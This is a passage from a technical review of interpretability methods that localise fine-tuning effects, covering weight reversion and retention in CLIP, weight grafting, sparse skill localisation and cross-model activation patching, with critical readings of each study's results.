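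*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes parallel cases in circuits, where connections can combine like an AND gate (joint), an OR gate (redundant) or an adder (additive). Switching inputs off one at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate, and switching them on one at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same framework to models after further training.

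Whether the parts of an update look additive, redundant or joint also depends on the score. Suppose a classifier is right whenever the margin of the correct class is above zero, and each of the update's two parts adds 2 to that margin. If the base margin is −1, either part alone raises it to 1 and both raise it to 3. The parts are additive in margin but redundant in accuracy, since either one is enough for a correct answer. If the base margin is −3, one part raises it only to −1 and both raise it to 1, so the parts look joint in accuracy.

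Some methods use only half of the comparison. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weights that make a fine-tuned model better at following instructions. It copies the fine-tuned weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron into the base model and measures how much of the difference between the models this reproduces. The layer-9 example illustrates why it intervenes on weights instead of activations. Because judging long free-form answers is unreliable, it uses an internal score that measures how closely the activation at a chosen layer and token points in a direction associated with having an instruction.

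This method retains single components, so it can find weights that are sufficient on their own but misses weights that work only in combination. To screen millions of neurons, Sun and colleagues use a first-order estimate instead of the experiment. They multiply each weight's change by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, then sum the products. This sum treats the weights' effects as additive, so it cannot detect interactions. They still use the exact replacement for attention heads and to check the highest-ranked candidates.

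### Reversion and retention in CLIP

Liao and colleagues applied both edits to CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and phrases into one shared space and classifies a picture by choosing the closest class description. They fine-tuned the larger version on four recognition tasks: flower species, aircraft types, land use in satellite images, and patterns in financial charts they had generated. They then repeated the flower task with a smaller version. Training could change only the last six blocks of the image network, and the class descriptions stayed fixed.

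They divided the update by component. The value and output matrices (VO) determine what an attention head writes into the residual stream, and the query and key matrices (QK) determine where it attends. The MLP blocks and the normalisation parameters make up the rest.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery from VO | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
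| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.0 points | 0.808 | 1.4 points | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 1.5 points | 0.547 | 5.0 points | 0.862 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% → 97.7% | 1.0 points | 0.869 | 2.4 points | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 6.1 points | 0.428 | 12.7 points | 0.682 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 3.0 points | 0.438 | 12.4 points | 0.808 |

The chart-reading task comes close to the redundant case. Reverting the VO updates left accuracy at 98.5 per cent, and the same edit raised accuracy very slightly in two further training runs. Yet keeping only the VO updates raised accuracy from the base model's 13.6 per cent to 82.2 per cent. Someone who had run only the reversion would have concluded that the VO updates played no part in reading charts.

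The results on the other tasks are less extreme. On aircraft, reverting the MLP updates removed 12.7 points, or 29 per cent of the gain, while retaining only those updates recovered 68 per cent. On all five tasks, reverting the VO, QK or MLP updates removed a smaller share of the gain than retaining them alone recovered, so each group's interaction with the rest of the update is negative. The QK updates alone recovered between 13 and 35 per cent of the gain, and the normalisation parameters recovered none.

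The VO reversion leaves one set of biases at its fine-tuned values, so the two VO edits are not exact opposites. Biases made little difference, however, as returning all of them to their base values in the VO-retained chart model lowered accuracy only from 82.2 to 81.9 per cent.

#### Accuracy, loss and margin

The results differ when measured by margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class. Reverting VO lowered the average margin on all five tasks. On the charts, it fell from 7.58 to 6.06 while accuracy did not change. The VO update alone recovered only 23 to 28 per cent of the margin gain, while the MLP updates recovered 47 to 69 per cent. The results for cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct class, fall between those for accuracy and margin. Reverting VO did not measurably increase loss on the charts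 or the satellite images, but clearly increased it on the other three tasks.

If the parts are roughly additive, their recoveries should sum to about 1. In the results that Liao and colleagues report, the accuracy recoveries of VO, QK and MLP sum to 2.13 on the charts and to between 1.30 and 2.18 across the five tasks. The margin recoveries sum to 1.12 on the charts and to between 0.84 and 1.12 across the tasks. Interactions that cancel out could produce the same totals, but more likely much of the redundancy comes from the threshold in the accuracy score, as in the example with a base margin of −1. Each component raises the right class's score, and on an easy task one component is often enough to cross the threshold.

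#### Random subsets of equal size

Liao and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently large piece of the update would recover much of the gain. In each layer, they kept a random selection of individual weight changes, as many as there are entries in that layer's VO matrices, and reverted everything else. They repeated this with ten selections per task.

| Task | Recovery of the loss improvement from VO weights | From random weights, average of ten |
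|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.745 | 0.555 |
| Flowers | 0.629 | 0.344 |
| Satellite images | 0.820 | 0.609 |
| Aircraft | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 0.484 | 0.260 |

The VO weights did better than every random selection on every task, so it matters which changes are kept. The random selections still recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement with only a sixth of the weight changes. That recovery is less surprising given that keeping a random sixth of the entries of every matrix produces, on average, the full update at one sixth of its strength, plus noise. The test therefore compares all of one component's change with a weak version of the whole update. It also matches the number of changed weights but not the overall size of the change.

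#### Do the parts fix the same mistakes?

If the VO and MLP updates are redundant, they should correct the same errors. The base model misclassified 674 of the 780 chart images, and both retained models corrected 532 of these errors (79 per cent). On aircraft, both corrected only 345 of 1,379 errors (25 per cent), and they gave the same wrong answer on another 448.

A large overlap is almost inevitable when both models correct nearly everything, so Liao and colleagues also compared it with the overlap expected from two independent models with the same success rates. The observed overlap was only 2 percentage points higher on the charts and 11 points higher on aircraft. Some of that difference may come from easy pictures that any partial update would get right. Liao and colleagues call the overlap "operational redundancy" and limit the term to shared behaviour, since attention and MLP blocks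 that give the same answers may compute them differently.

#### Removing readable directions

Liao and colleagues first tested whether the changes to attention heads' weights were readable. For each head, they calculated how fine-tuning had changed the product of its value and output matrices, and took the two directions in which the change was largest. They mapped these directions into CLIP's shared space and selected the ten nearest phrases from a dictionary of over a thousand entries. A head counted as readable if one of the ten phrases came from the task and matched more closely than 99.9 per cent of random directions did.

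On the charts, 41 of 96 heads passed. When the researchers trained on the same images with generic phrases in place of the financial class descriptions, the model still learned the task, but no head passed. This controlled comparison supports the claim that the choice of class descriptions causes the readable directions to appear in the weights. It doesn't show whether the model uses those directions, and testing that requires editing the weights.

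The researchers took models that had kept only the VO update and removed either the readable directions or the same number of random directions from the same heads. Removing the readable directions did more damage on all five tasks. The difference was 0.37 of the gain on the charts, 0.74 on the satellite images and 0.08 to 0.18 on the other three. Only the satellite images met the standard the researchers had set before the test, which was a loss of at least half the recovery that VO provides.

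In the fully fine-tuned chart model, a slightly different version of the same removal lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. The directions therefore matter much more when the MLP updates are absent, which again fits redundancy. Unlike a reversion, the removal deletes everything a head writes along a direction, including what the base model already wrote there. In the chart model, the whole operator was on average 28 times as large along these directions as the fine-tuning change. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore come from removing abilities the base model already had.

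#### A prediction that failed

Liao and colleagues predicted that reverting the VO updates would lose little of the fine-tuning gain, that retaining only those updates would recover at most a quarter of it, and that retaining only the MLP updates would recover at least half. The prediction failed on all five tasks, since the VO updates recovered at least 43 per cent on each. Reporting this failure makes their main result more credible, because they were looking for evidence that the VO changes did little. They added the loss and margin measurements and the random subsets after they knew the accuracy results.

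All of this evidence comes from image classifiers trained with one recipe. Most of the figures also come from a single trained model per task, so their confidence intervals account for variation in the test images but not between training runs.

### Grafting weights at chosen tokens

Retention as described so far creates one new model and uses it for the whole prompt. In a language model, the same matrix works at every token position, so its update might matter where the model reads a name, where it produces the answer, or both. Nief and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with dynamic weight grafting, which gives every position its own mask. They write the weights of component c at token t as

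θ_c(t) = base weights if γ_c(t) = 0, fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1

The procedure works through the prompt one token at a time:

1. Decide for each position which weight matrices should come from the fine-tuned model.
2. Load the matrices for the first position into the base model and process that token only.
3. Store the keys and values that the attention heads compute there, then restore the base weights.
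4. Load the matrices for the next position and process that token, letting it attend to the stored keys and values.
5. Continue to the last token and read off the prediction.

A later token processed with base weights can still use information that fine-tuned weights produced earlier, so the procedure avoids the overwriting that limits activation patching.

Nief and colleagues invented 1,000 films and assigned real actors to them, so that the base models could not know the answers. They described each film in five short articles and five question-and-answer texts, and fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on these texts. The main test was to complete a sentence such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

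#### Enrichment and recall

They first used all the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and none at the others. In all four models, using the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token nearly restored the performance of the fully fine-tuned model.

Using fine-tuned weights at just one of the two positions is sometimes enough to recover the co-star. When they are used only at the actor's name, the model adds facts about the actor to the residual stream there, and the base weights can later read out the co-star. Nief and colleagues call this route enrichment. When the fine-tuned weights are used only at the last token, the representation of the actor contains nothing new, but the final computation can still find the co-star. This route, which they call recall, was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

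In the test sentence, the last token is also the relation's preposition, so the model might be responding to the word rather than the position. To check this, the researchers tried a question that ends in "A: An actor named", and the last position was still important.

To look for other routes, they then used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the actor's name and the last token. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, about the same as in the base model. This complement test reverts both positions together and removes almost the entire gain, while retaining the update only at those positions recovers almost all of it. Together, the two positions are therefore close to necessary and sufficient for this task.

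How the two positions relate varies from model to model. When Nief and colleagues reverted only the last token, performance dropped to almost zero in Gemma, Llama and Pythia but stayed much higher in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL can evidently extract the co-star before the last token and pass it on. The researchers suspect this but did not trace the mechanism.

#### Which weights perform the recall

Nief and colleagues next tested which components mattered in the last token's computation. They took the model that had learned the form of the sentences but not the tested pairs in the required order, and replaced some of its matrices with those from the model that had learned both. Transferring the attention output matrices and MLP blocks together worked nearly as well as transferring all the attention and MLP weights. Leaving out the attention output matrices clearly reduced accuracy. In Gemma and Llama,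 most of the effect came from components in the last quarter of the layers.

The remaining attention matrices seemed to matter little only because both models could already handle such sentences. A hybrid built on the base model also needed attention weights trained on the form of the task. An earlier study by other researchers found that knocking out attention did more damage than knocking out MLP blocks. The results are compatible because knocking out attention removes both the general ability to move information and whatever fine-tuning added to it.

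#### How far the result extends

The score is lenient. In one sample from Gemma with only the last token grafted, the model gave "John" a probability of 0.90 and the first token of the right name 0.008, which ranked fifth and counted as a success. Nief and colleagues report the same pattern across positions when they allow fewer or more guesses, but each route by itself looks weaker under a stricter score. So "either route can be enough" means that either route can bring the right name near the top, which doesn't necessarily make the model say it.

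Gentler fine-tuning, with a lower learning rate and ordinary text mixed in, also weakened the individual routes. Replacing the artificial texts with Wikipedia articles about 20 real films released after Gemma, and five rewrites of each article, had the same effect. In both settings, the actor's name and the last token together still performed well. The redundancy of the routes therefore depends on the training as well as the task.

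A failed graft is harder to interpret than a successful one. Grafted models sometimes assigned most of their probability to words like "the", which Nief and colleagues attribute to mixed signals from weights that had not been trained to work together. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the grafted part lacks the information or that the rest of the network cannot use it.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient part

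The idea of grafting weights to locate a skill goes back to Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They did not divide the update by component. They searched among all individual parameters for a tiny set that would be enough:

choose γ to minimise L(θ₀ + γ ∘ Δθ), with at most s ones in γ

L is the loss on the task. Gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so they replaced each entry with a number between 0 and 1. They started from the few parameters that had changed most and took 100 small steps.

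They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that classifies text, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Grafts of at most 0.01 per cent of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) retained at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On film reviews, the fine-tuned model scored 92.3 per cent and the graft 92.4. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0 per cent and the graft 84.7.

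These percentages are shares of the accuracy, not of the gain. On the second task, 84.7 is 96 per cent of 88.0. But guessing gives about 50 per cent, so the graft recovers 91 per cent of the improvement over guessing, which is still remarkable for so few parameters.

The graft's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than the full model's did. On film reviews, the average mismatch was 3.1 percentage points for the graft and 7.4 for the full model. Panigrahi and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it may well be one. But it also means the graft recovers the answers without recovering everything that fine-tuning did to the model's confidence, much as VO retention in CLIP restored accuracy better than margins.

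The skill also depends on the base values of the remaining parameters. When the researchers set the parameters outside the selected region to zero instead, even keeping 90 per cent of the network did not preserve the skill. The few thousand numbers are therefore enough to make the base model perform the task, but they do not contain the skill by themselves.

The result also depends on the optimiser. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a widely used alternative, good sparse grafts existed only if training also penalised the total movement of the weights. Both optimisers can reach similar accuracy on these tasks, so whether a skill is confined to a small set of parameters depends on how the model was trained, even when performance is similar. This evidence does not establish that fine-tuning in general stores skills in 0.01 per cent of the parameters.

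A later method, *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), penalizes the size of the mask during the search, which gives finer control over the number of selected parameters. It performed about the same on twelve language tasks, and on eight vision tasks it gave better results when the researchers combined several fine-tuned models into one.

Both methods train the mask to succeed, which creates a problem similar to that of trained directions in activation patching. A search for a sufficient set selects the parameters that work best in isolation, but the full model may also rely on others. Reverting the selected region in the fine-tuned model and testing how well the rest of the update performs would show whether the model needs that region.

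### The size of a change as evidence

A simpler approach is to assume that the parameters that changed most matter most. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, report results that seem to support this. They trained models to judge whether they could answer a factual question, and measured how well a model's claims to know the answer separated questions it got right from those it got wrong. On this scale, zero is chance and values around 1 are moderate.

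Fine-tuning raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.20 to 0.93. When Park and colleagues kept only the largest tenth of the weight changes, the model scored 0.75, which recovered about three quarters of the improvement. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the largest tenth recovered 78 and 83 per cent. Adding changes from the smallest up had almost no effect until 60 per cent of them were in place. So for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the largest 40 per cent were enough by themselves, and the remaining changes did very little without them.

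The data can be explained without the specialised subnetwork that Park and colleagues suggest may be responsible. Their training method adds random noise to 32 copies of the model in each of 750 rounds and moves the weights towards the copies that do best, so the final update is a weighted sum of thousands of random vectors. The entries of such a sum tend to follow a bell curve, where the largest tenth account for about 44 per cent of the squared length of the whole update and the smallest 60 per cent for about 13 per cent. Sorting the changes by size alone would therefore make the largest ones look special, even if no parameter had a special role. The researchers also found the influential weights spread fairly evenly over layers and component types, as one would expect on this simpler account. A random set of changes with the same total length would be a better comparison than one with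 the same number of entries.

Other results count against using the size of a weight change as a guide to its importance. When the sets were very small, Panigrahi and colleagues' learned regions did much better than the parameters that had changed most. In the CLIP chart model, the MLP and VO weights changed by almost the same proportion, but the MLP updates recovered more of the gain on every measure. The VO operators changed by only about 1 per cent, yet retaining the VO update alone raised accuracy from 13.6 to 82.2 per cent.

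#### Similar changes with different effects

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, provide the clearest case of weight changes that do almost nothing. They froze LoRA's A matrix and trained only a small number of entries in B. They chose these entries either at random or by first measuring gradients on a few examples and picking the entries with the strongest signal.

The two choices usually performed about equally well in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers. They differed much more under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. On school-level maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 9.5 per cent before training and 9.8 per cent after GRPO with 10,000 random entries. With 10,000 chosen entries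 it scored 64.2 per cent, slightly above the 62.8 per cent it reached with ordinary LoRA.

On a harder set of maths problems, the random entries changed by about as much overall as the chosen entries, but the model's most probable next tokens remained nearly the same as before training. Sehanobish and Lovering explain this by the consistency of the gradients. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average similarity between the gradients at different steps was 0.76 in supervised training and 0.04 in GRPO, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Most entries in GRPO are therefore updated in unrelated directions, so they move away from their starting values without building up a useful change.

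The contrast between chosen and random entries did not always hold. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that already had instruction training, training only random entries raised accuracy on the harder problems from 43.6 to 50.2 per cent, almost as much as training chosen ones. Restricting which parameters can learn also differs from retaining part of a finished update, because it tests what training can achieve with those parameters. Without the restriction, the same ability might have ended up in other parameters.

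Sehanobish and Lovering therefore also reverted parts of finished LoRA updates. They set entries of B back to zero, their value before training, either at random or in order of a score based on gradients rather than the size of the change. Removing high-scoring entries reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones in all four combinations of model and dataset. In the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder problems, where the whole update had added 21.6 points, the effect peaked at 12.2 points. This is direct evidence that the high-scoring entries matter in the trained model.

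A gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a parameter, which the size of its change does not show. A small change to a weight that multiplies a large activation can alter the output more than a large change to a weight whose input is usually close to zero. Large weight changes and large activation changes can also occur in different places. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, selecting the 1 per cent of output channels with the largest weight changes and the 1 per cent with the largest activation differences. The two sets shared 3.8 to 5.6 per cent of their members, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

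## Patching activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Editing weights shows which parts of an update can produce a behaviour, but not which activations carry it while the model runs. To find those activations, researchers can use cross-model patching. They run the base and fine-tuned models on the same input, then rerun the base model with its weights unchanged, replacing chosen activations with the fine-tuned model's values. Recovery, like retention, is a share of the full fine-tuning gain, in this case the share that the patched base model achieves. Unlike ordinary patching, which compares two prompts in one model, cross-model patching keeps the input constant. Any effect must therefore come from the difference in weights, although the patch doesn't reveal which weights are responsible.

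### Entity tracking

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to explain why training a language model on arithmetic makes it better at tracking which object is in which box. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then ask what one of them contains. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions.

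The researchers first used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. The last heads in the circuit, called value fetchers, attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Earlier heads find the object's position in the list and pass it on. To check this, the researchers took the earlier heads' outputs from a prompt whose answer was, for example, the third object listed, and copied them into a run on another prompt. The model then tended to name the third object in that prompt's list, so the heads transmit the object's position rather than its name. The corresponding heads behaved the same way in all four models, which is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning preserved the mechanism.

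The researchers then tested the base model's circuit inside each fine-tuned model by mean-ablating all other heads and leaving the MLP blocks intact.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

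Prakash and colleagues report that the circuit preserves at least 88 per cent of each model's accuracy, but the base model already had most of that accuracy. Arithmetic training raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points but that of the original 72-head circuit by only 6 or 7, so the circuit accounts for less than half of the gain. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one.

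For the cross-model test, the researchers patched the outputs of groups of heads from these larger circuits into Llama. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and patching the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably. The base model can therefore use the fine-tuned activations, which wasn't guaranteed, since fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information.

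The full recovery does not show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers, because their outputs reflect every earlier weight change and the patched groups could include heads from outside the original circuit. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the additional heads and better encoding in the shared heads contribute. They also point out that one task and three fine-tuned models are not enough to show whether fine-tuning typically preserves a mechanism.

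### Patching a whole layer

Patching every position of a layer always recovers 100 per cent of the effect within one model, but not necessarily between two. If a researcher inserts the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model at every token after layer 10, the output is exactly that of a network with the fine-tuned token embeddings and first ten layers, and base weights from there on.

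Recovery at layer 10 is therefore cumulative, and isolating layer 10's own contribution requires a comparison with recovery at layer 9. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches hidden states between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, one layer at a time, and measures the change in log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x), where y⁺ is the answer that annotators preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. The paper describes this change as the causal contribution of the layer's activations. That description is accurate, but a large change is not evidence that preference training changed that layer's weights.

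Researchers can also patch activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one. *Representational Inertia* (2026) does this at one layer and reports that it can reverse the fine-tuned behaviour. When it does, the fine-tuned weights in later layers are not enough to produce the behaviour from the base model's activations.

Patching activations at only some tokens shows more precisely where two models differ. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this in both directions, using two open language models and prompts that contain an instruction and a text. On textbook summaries, the score was −0.12 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning. Swapping the activations at the tokens of the text transferred none of this difference at any of the 12 layers tested. Inserting the fine-tuned activations at the positions after the text lowered the base model's score to −0.50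 at layer 12, and the reverse patch raised the fine-tuned model's score to −0.02 at layer 14. So in OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed what the model does with the text after reading it, not how it represents the text.

In the other model, Apertus, inserting fine-tuned activations after the text at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. A base model with some fine-tuned activations is a hybrid that nobody trained, and it can behave in a way that neither original model does. Patching in both directions helps to reveal such cases.

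### Specialist mediators

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) uses cross-model patching to search a whole network for the few components that mediate a fine-tuning gain. Patching an ideal set of components recovers the gain on the trained subject and barely changes the score on other subjects.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes the computations of only a few components. Asiaee proves that patching the outputs of all the changed components makes the base model reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly on every input. The proof goes through the components in the order they run. The first component either has a patched output or performs an unchanged computation on the same input, so its output matches the fine-tuned model's. The next component therefore receives the same inputs as in the fine-tuned model, and the same argument applies to each later component, up to the model's output.

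Patching an unchanged head can also recover the whole gain if that head copies a changed component's signal, as the layer-9 head does in the earlier example, so full recovery does not show that the patched component changed.

#### Counting one effect twice

Ordinary fine-tuning changes almost every component, so patching a small set of them usually recovers only part of the gain. The effects of patching components one at a time cannot simply be added up, and Asiaee gives a simple example of why. Suppose component u passes a number to v, v passes it to the output, and fine-tuning raises the number at u from 0 to 1. Patching either component alone raises the output by 1, so the two effects sum to 2. But patching both raises the output by only 1, because the patch at v overwrites the number from u.

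Only u has changed here, but the scores look just like those of a redundant update, in which either of two parts is enough. Single-site patching therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A weight edit can, because here reverting u's weights would remove the whole gain and reverting v's would do nothing. Asiaee uses single-component scores only to rank candidates, then patches the highest-ranked ones together and measures their joint recovery.

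#### Tests with known answers

To check whether patching finds the right components, Asiaee built a small transformer with 16 heads that classifies sequences by reading label tokens at three positions. Asiaee then trained only three chosen heads on fine-tuning data in which the informative tokens were at three other positions. In one variant, Asiaee added noise to the other heads. In another, Asiaee copied the fine-tuned heads' weights into three distractor heads and scaled the distractors' outputs down to 5 per cent, so their activations changed a lot but had little effect.

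The table shows the overlap between the heads each method selected and the three heads that learned. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, so a method that selects three heads and gets two right scores 0.5.

| Method | Plain | With noise | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the most useful head at each step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
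| Rank heads by patching each one alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Rank heads by the size of their activation change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Ranking components by activation size works perfectly unless there are distractors, which are heads that change a lot without affecting the output. The stepwise search works better with distractors, but the experiments on real language models instead rank components by patching each one alone. With distractors, that method scores 0.64 against 0.48 for activation size, a difference about as large as the standard error of either score.

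Even the best set of three heads recovered only 71 per cent of the gain in the plain version. The patch replaced each head's activation before its output matrix, which fine-tuning had also changed. The exact-recovery result holds only if the patch comes after everything that fine-tuning changed.

#### Results in Pythia

Asiaee then fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples from each of three question sets: school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe (PubMedQA). The search covered 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, a total of 408 components. The larger Pythia-1.4B has the same number of components, and Asiaee fine-tuned it once, on the biomedical questions.

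The score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token, which marks where the model should stop. The model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. Gains are in nats, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies the typical probability of a correct token by about 2.7.

| Task | Gain from fine-tuning | Recovered by 3 components | By 5 | By 16 | Share of gain from the end-of-sequence token |
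|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| Multiple choice | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% | 62% |
| Biomedical, larger model | 5.31 | 76% | 94% | 107% | 55% |

Patching all 408 components recovered between 99.7 and 101.3 per cent of the gain, so little of it depended on the parts that the search left out. The ranking in the table is based on scoring components in groups, which can miss effects that pass through other members of the group. Scoring each component individually changed the five-component recovery to 42, 97, 98 and 88 per cent. In the larger model, patching the three components with the largest activation changes gave a recovery of −80 per cent, making the base model much worse.

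The maths model also shows that patching components separately may have very different effects from patching them together. Patching every attention head recovered 74 per cent of the gain and patching every MLP block gave −161 per cent, but patching both together recovered all of it. The fine-tuned MLP outputs evidently do harm unless the attention outputs change with them.

#### What the five components carry

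The model learned almost nothing from fine-tuning about the 57 subjects tested in the second row of the table, so that row does not show that five components hold knowledge of them. Accuracy rose from 22.7 to 23.9 per cent, and guessing gives 25. The correct answer consists of one letter and the end-of-sequence token, and 89 per cent of the gain on this answer comes from the model learning to stop after the letter. A patch that restored only the stopping would therefore score 89 per cent. On the letter itself, the fine-tuned model did no better than a fixed guess based on how often each letter is correct.

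On the biomedical questions, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 54.1 per cent, but the fine-tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of the test questions, and always answering "yes" would score 54.0 per cent. About 93 per cent of its training examples had that answer. Accuracy on the maths problems rose only from 2.0 to 3.5 per cent, but little of that gain comes from the end-of-sequence token. Recovery needed the most components on the maths task, but the answers are also much longer, so three tasks can't establish that content is harder to localise than stopping. They also give no support to the idea that a few components contain subject knowledge.

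Asiaee says the results concern the likelihood of the answer sequence, including its format and where it stops. Ranking the components by their effect on accuracy instead gives a different order. On the multiple-choice questions, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.17 and 0 in the three training runs.

### Copying a head's output or transplanting its weights

Researchers can test whether a head's own weights are responsible by comparing two experiments, which *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) calls an activation graft and a parameter transplant. An activation graft copies the head's output from one version of a model into another. A parameter transplant copies the head's weights and lets the receiving model compute the output from its own activations.

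Suppose a head multiplies an incoming signal by a weight. In the base model both are 1, so the output is 1. In the fine-tuned model the weight is 2 and the signal is 3, so the output is 6. Patching the fine-tuned output into the base model gives 6, which recovers the whole gain of 5. Patching in only the weight gives 2 × 1 = 2, which recovers 20 per cent of the gain. Patching in only the signal gives 1 × 3 = 3, which recovers 40 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent requires both changes.

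| Graft | Transplant | What the results would show |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the behaviour | Recovers the behaviour | The head's new weights can produce a useful output from the receiving model's own activations. |
| Recovers the behaviour | Fails | The head's output carries the behaviour, but producing that output requires changes elsewhere. |
| Fails | Recovers the behaviour | The new weights work in the receiving model, but the copied output doesn't suit it or covers too few tokens. |
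| Fails | Fails | The head plays no part, or the receiving model needs other changes before it can use the head. |

Dahiya and Blondin compared stages of a model's original training instead of a base and a fine-tuned model, but the logic is the same. They used the indirect-object task, in which the right answer is the name mentioned once. For a period early in training, Pythia models score the repeated name higher. By the end of training, one head strongly lowers the repeated name's score. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head directs 93 per cent of its attention from the last token to the second mention of the name, up from less than 1 per cent at the low point of that early period.

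The researchers transplanted the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the model at its low point. As before, a positive score means the model prefers the right name.

| Model size | Score at the low point | After the transplant | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | 32% → 69% |
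| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 29% → 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 36% → 81% |

The early model thus already computes inputs that the mature head can use, and it mainly lacks the head itself. An activation graft could not have shown this, because the copied output would have included the work of all the earlier mature layers. But the head is not solely responsible. Replacing its output with an average in the finished models lowered the score by 1.6 to 2.7, though accuracy stayed between 78 and 99 per cent. The example is also favourable, because the researchers chose the head with the largest effect at the end of training.

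Sun and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with its instruction-trained version on requests for answers in capital letters. They used cross-model activation patching and their own weight-patching method, which copies single components from the fine-tuned model into its base. Activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked MLP neurons in early layers highest. Ablating a few of the highest-ranked heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The early neurons did well on both the ablation and restoration tests.

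Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons produce a signal that the heads collect and route. When they traced backwards from the top 20 heads, weight patching had also selected an average of 51 per cent of the neurons they reached. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same score, so some overlap is expected anyway. The ablation and restoration results are more convincing.

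### Carrying a behaviour and being the right place to change it

If a few components carry a behaviour, they may seem the obvious place to train or edit. Asiaee separates the two claims with an upper bound on how much worse a small trained adapter can be than the fully fine-tuned model:

extra loss ≤ L × (patching gap + imitation gap)

The constant L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. The patching gap is the average distance between the patched model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's. The imitation gap is the distance between the patched model's outputs and the closest outputs the adapter can produce with its few parameters. Good patching results can mean that the patching gap is small, but they don't measure the imitation gap, because a patch inserts the right values and an adapter has to compute them.

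Asiaee tested this by training LoRA adapters on Pythia-410M. In each comparison, all methods had the same number of trainable parameters, from about 0.4 to 4.7 million, and differed only in which blocks (layers) the adapter could update. The table shows average loss on test questions, so lower is better.

| Blocks that the adapter could update | Maths | Multiple choice | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
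| Those with the highest-ranked heads in patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| All blocks, at a lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| Random blocks | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Those whose weights changed most in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Those whose activations differed most between subjects | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |

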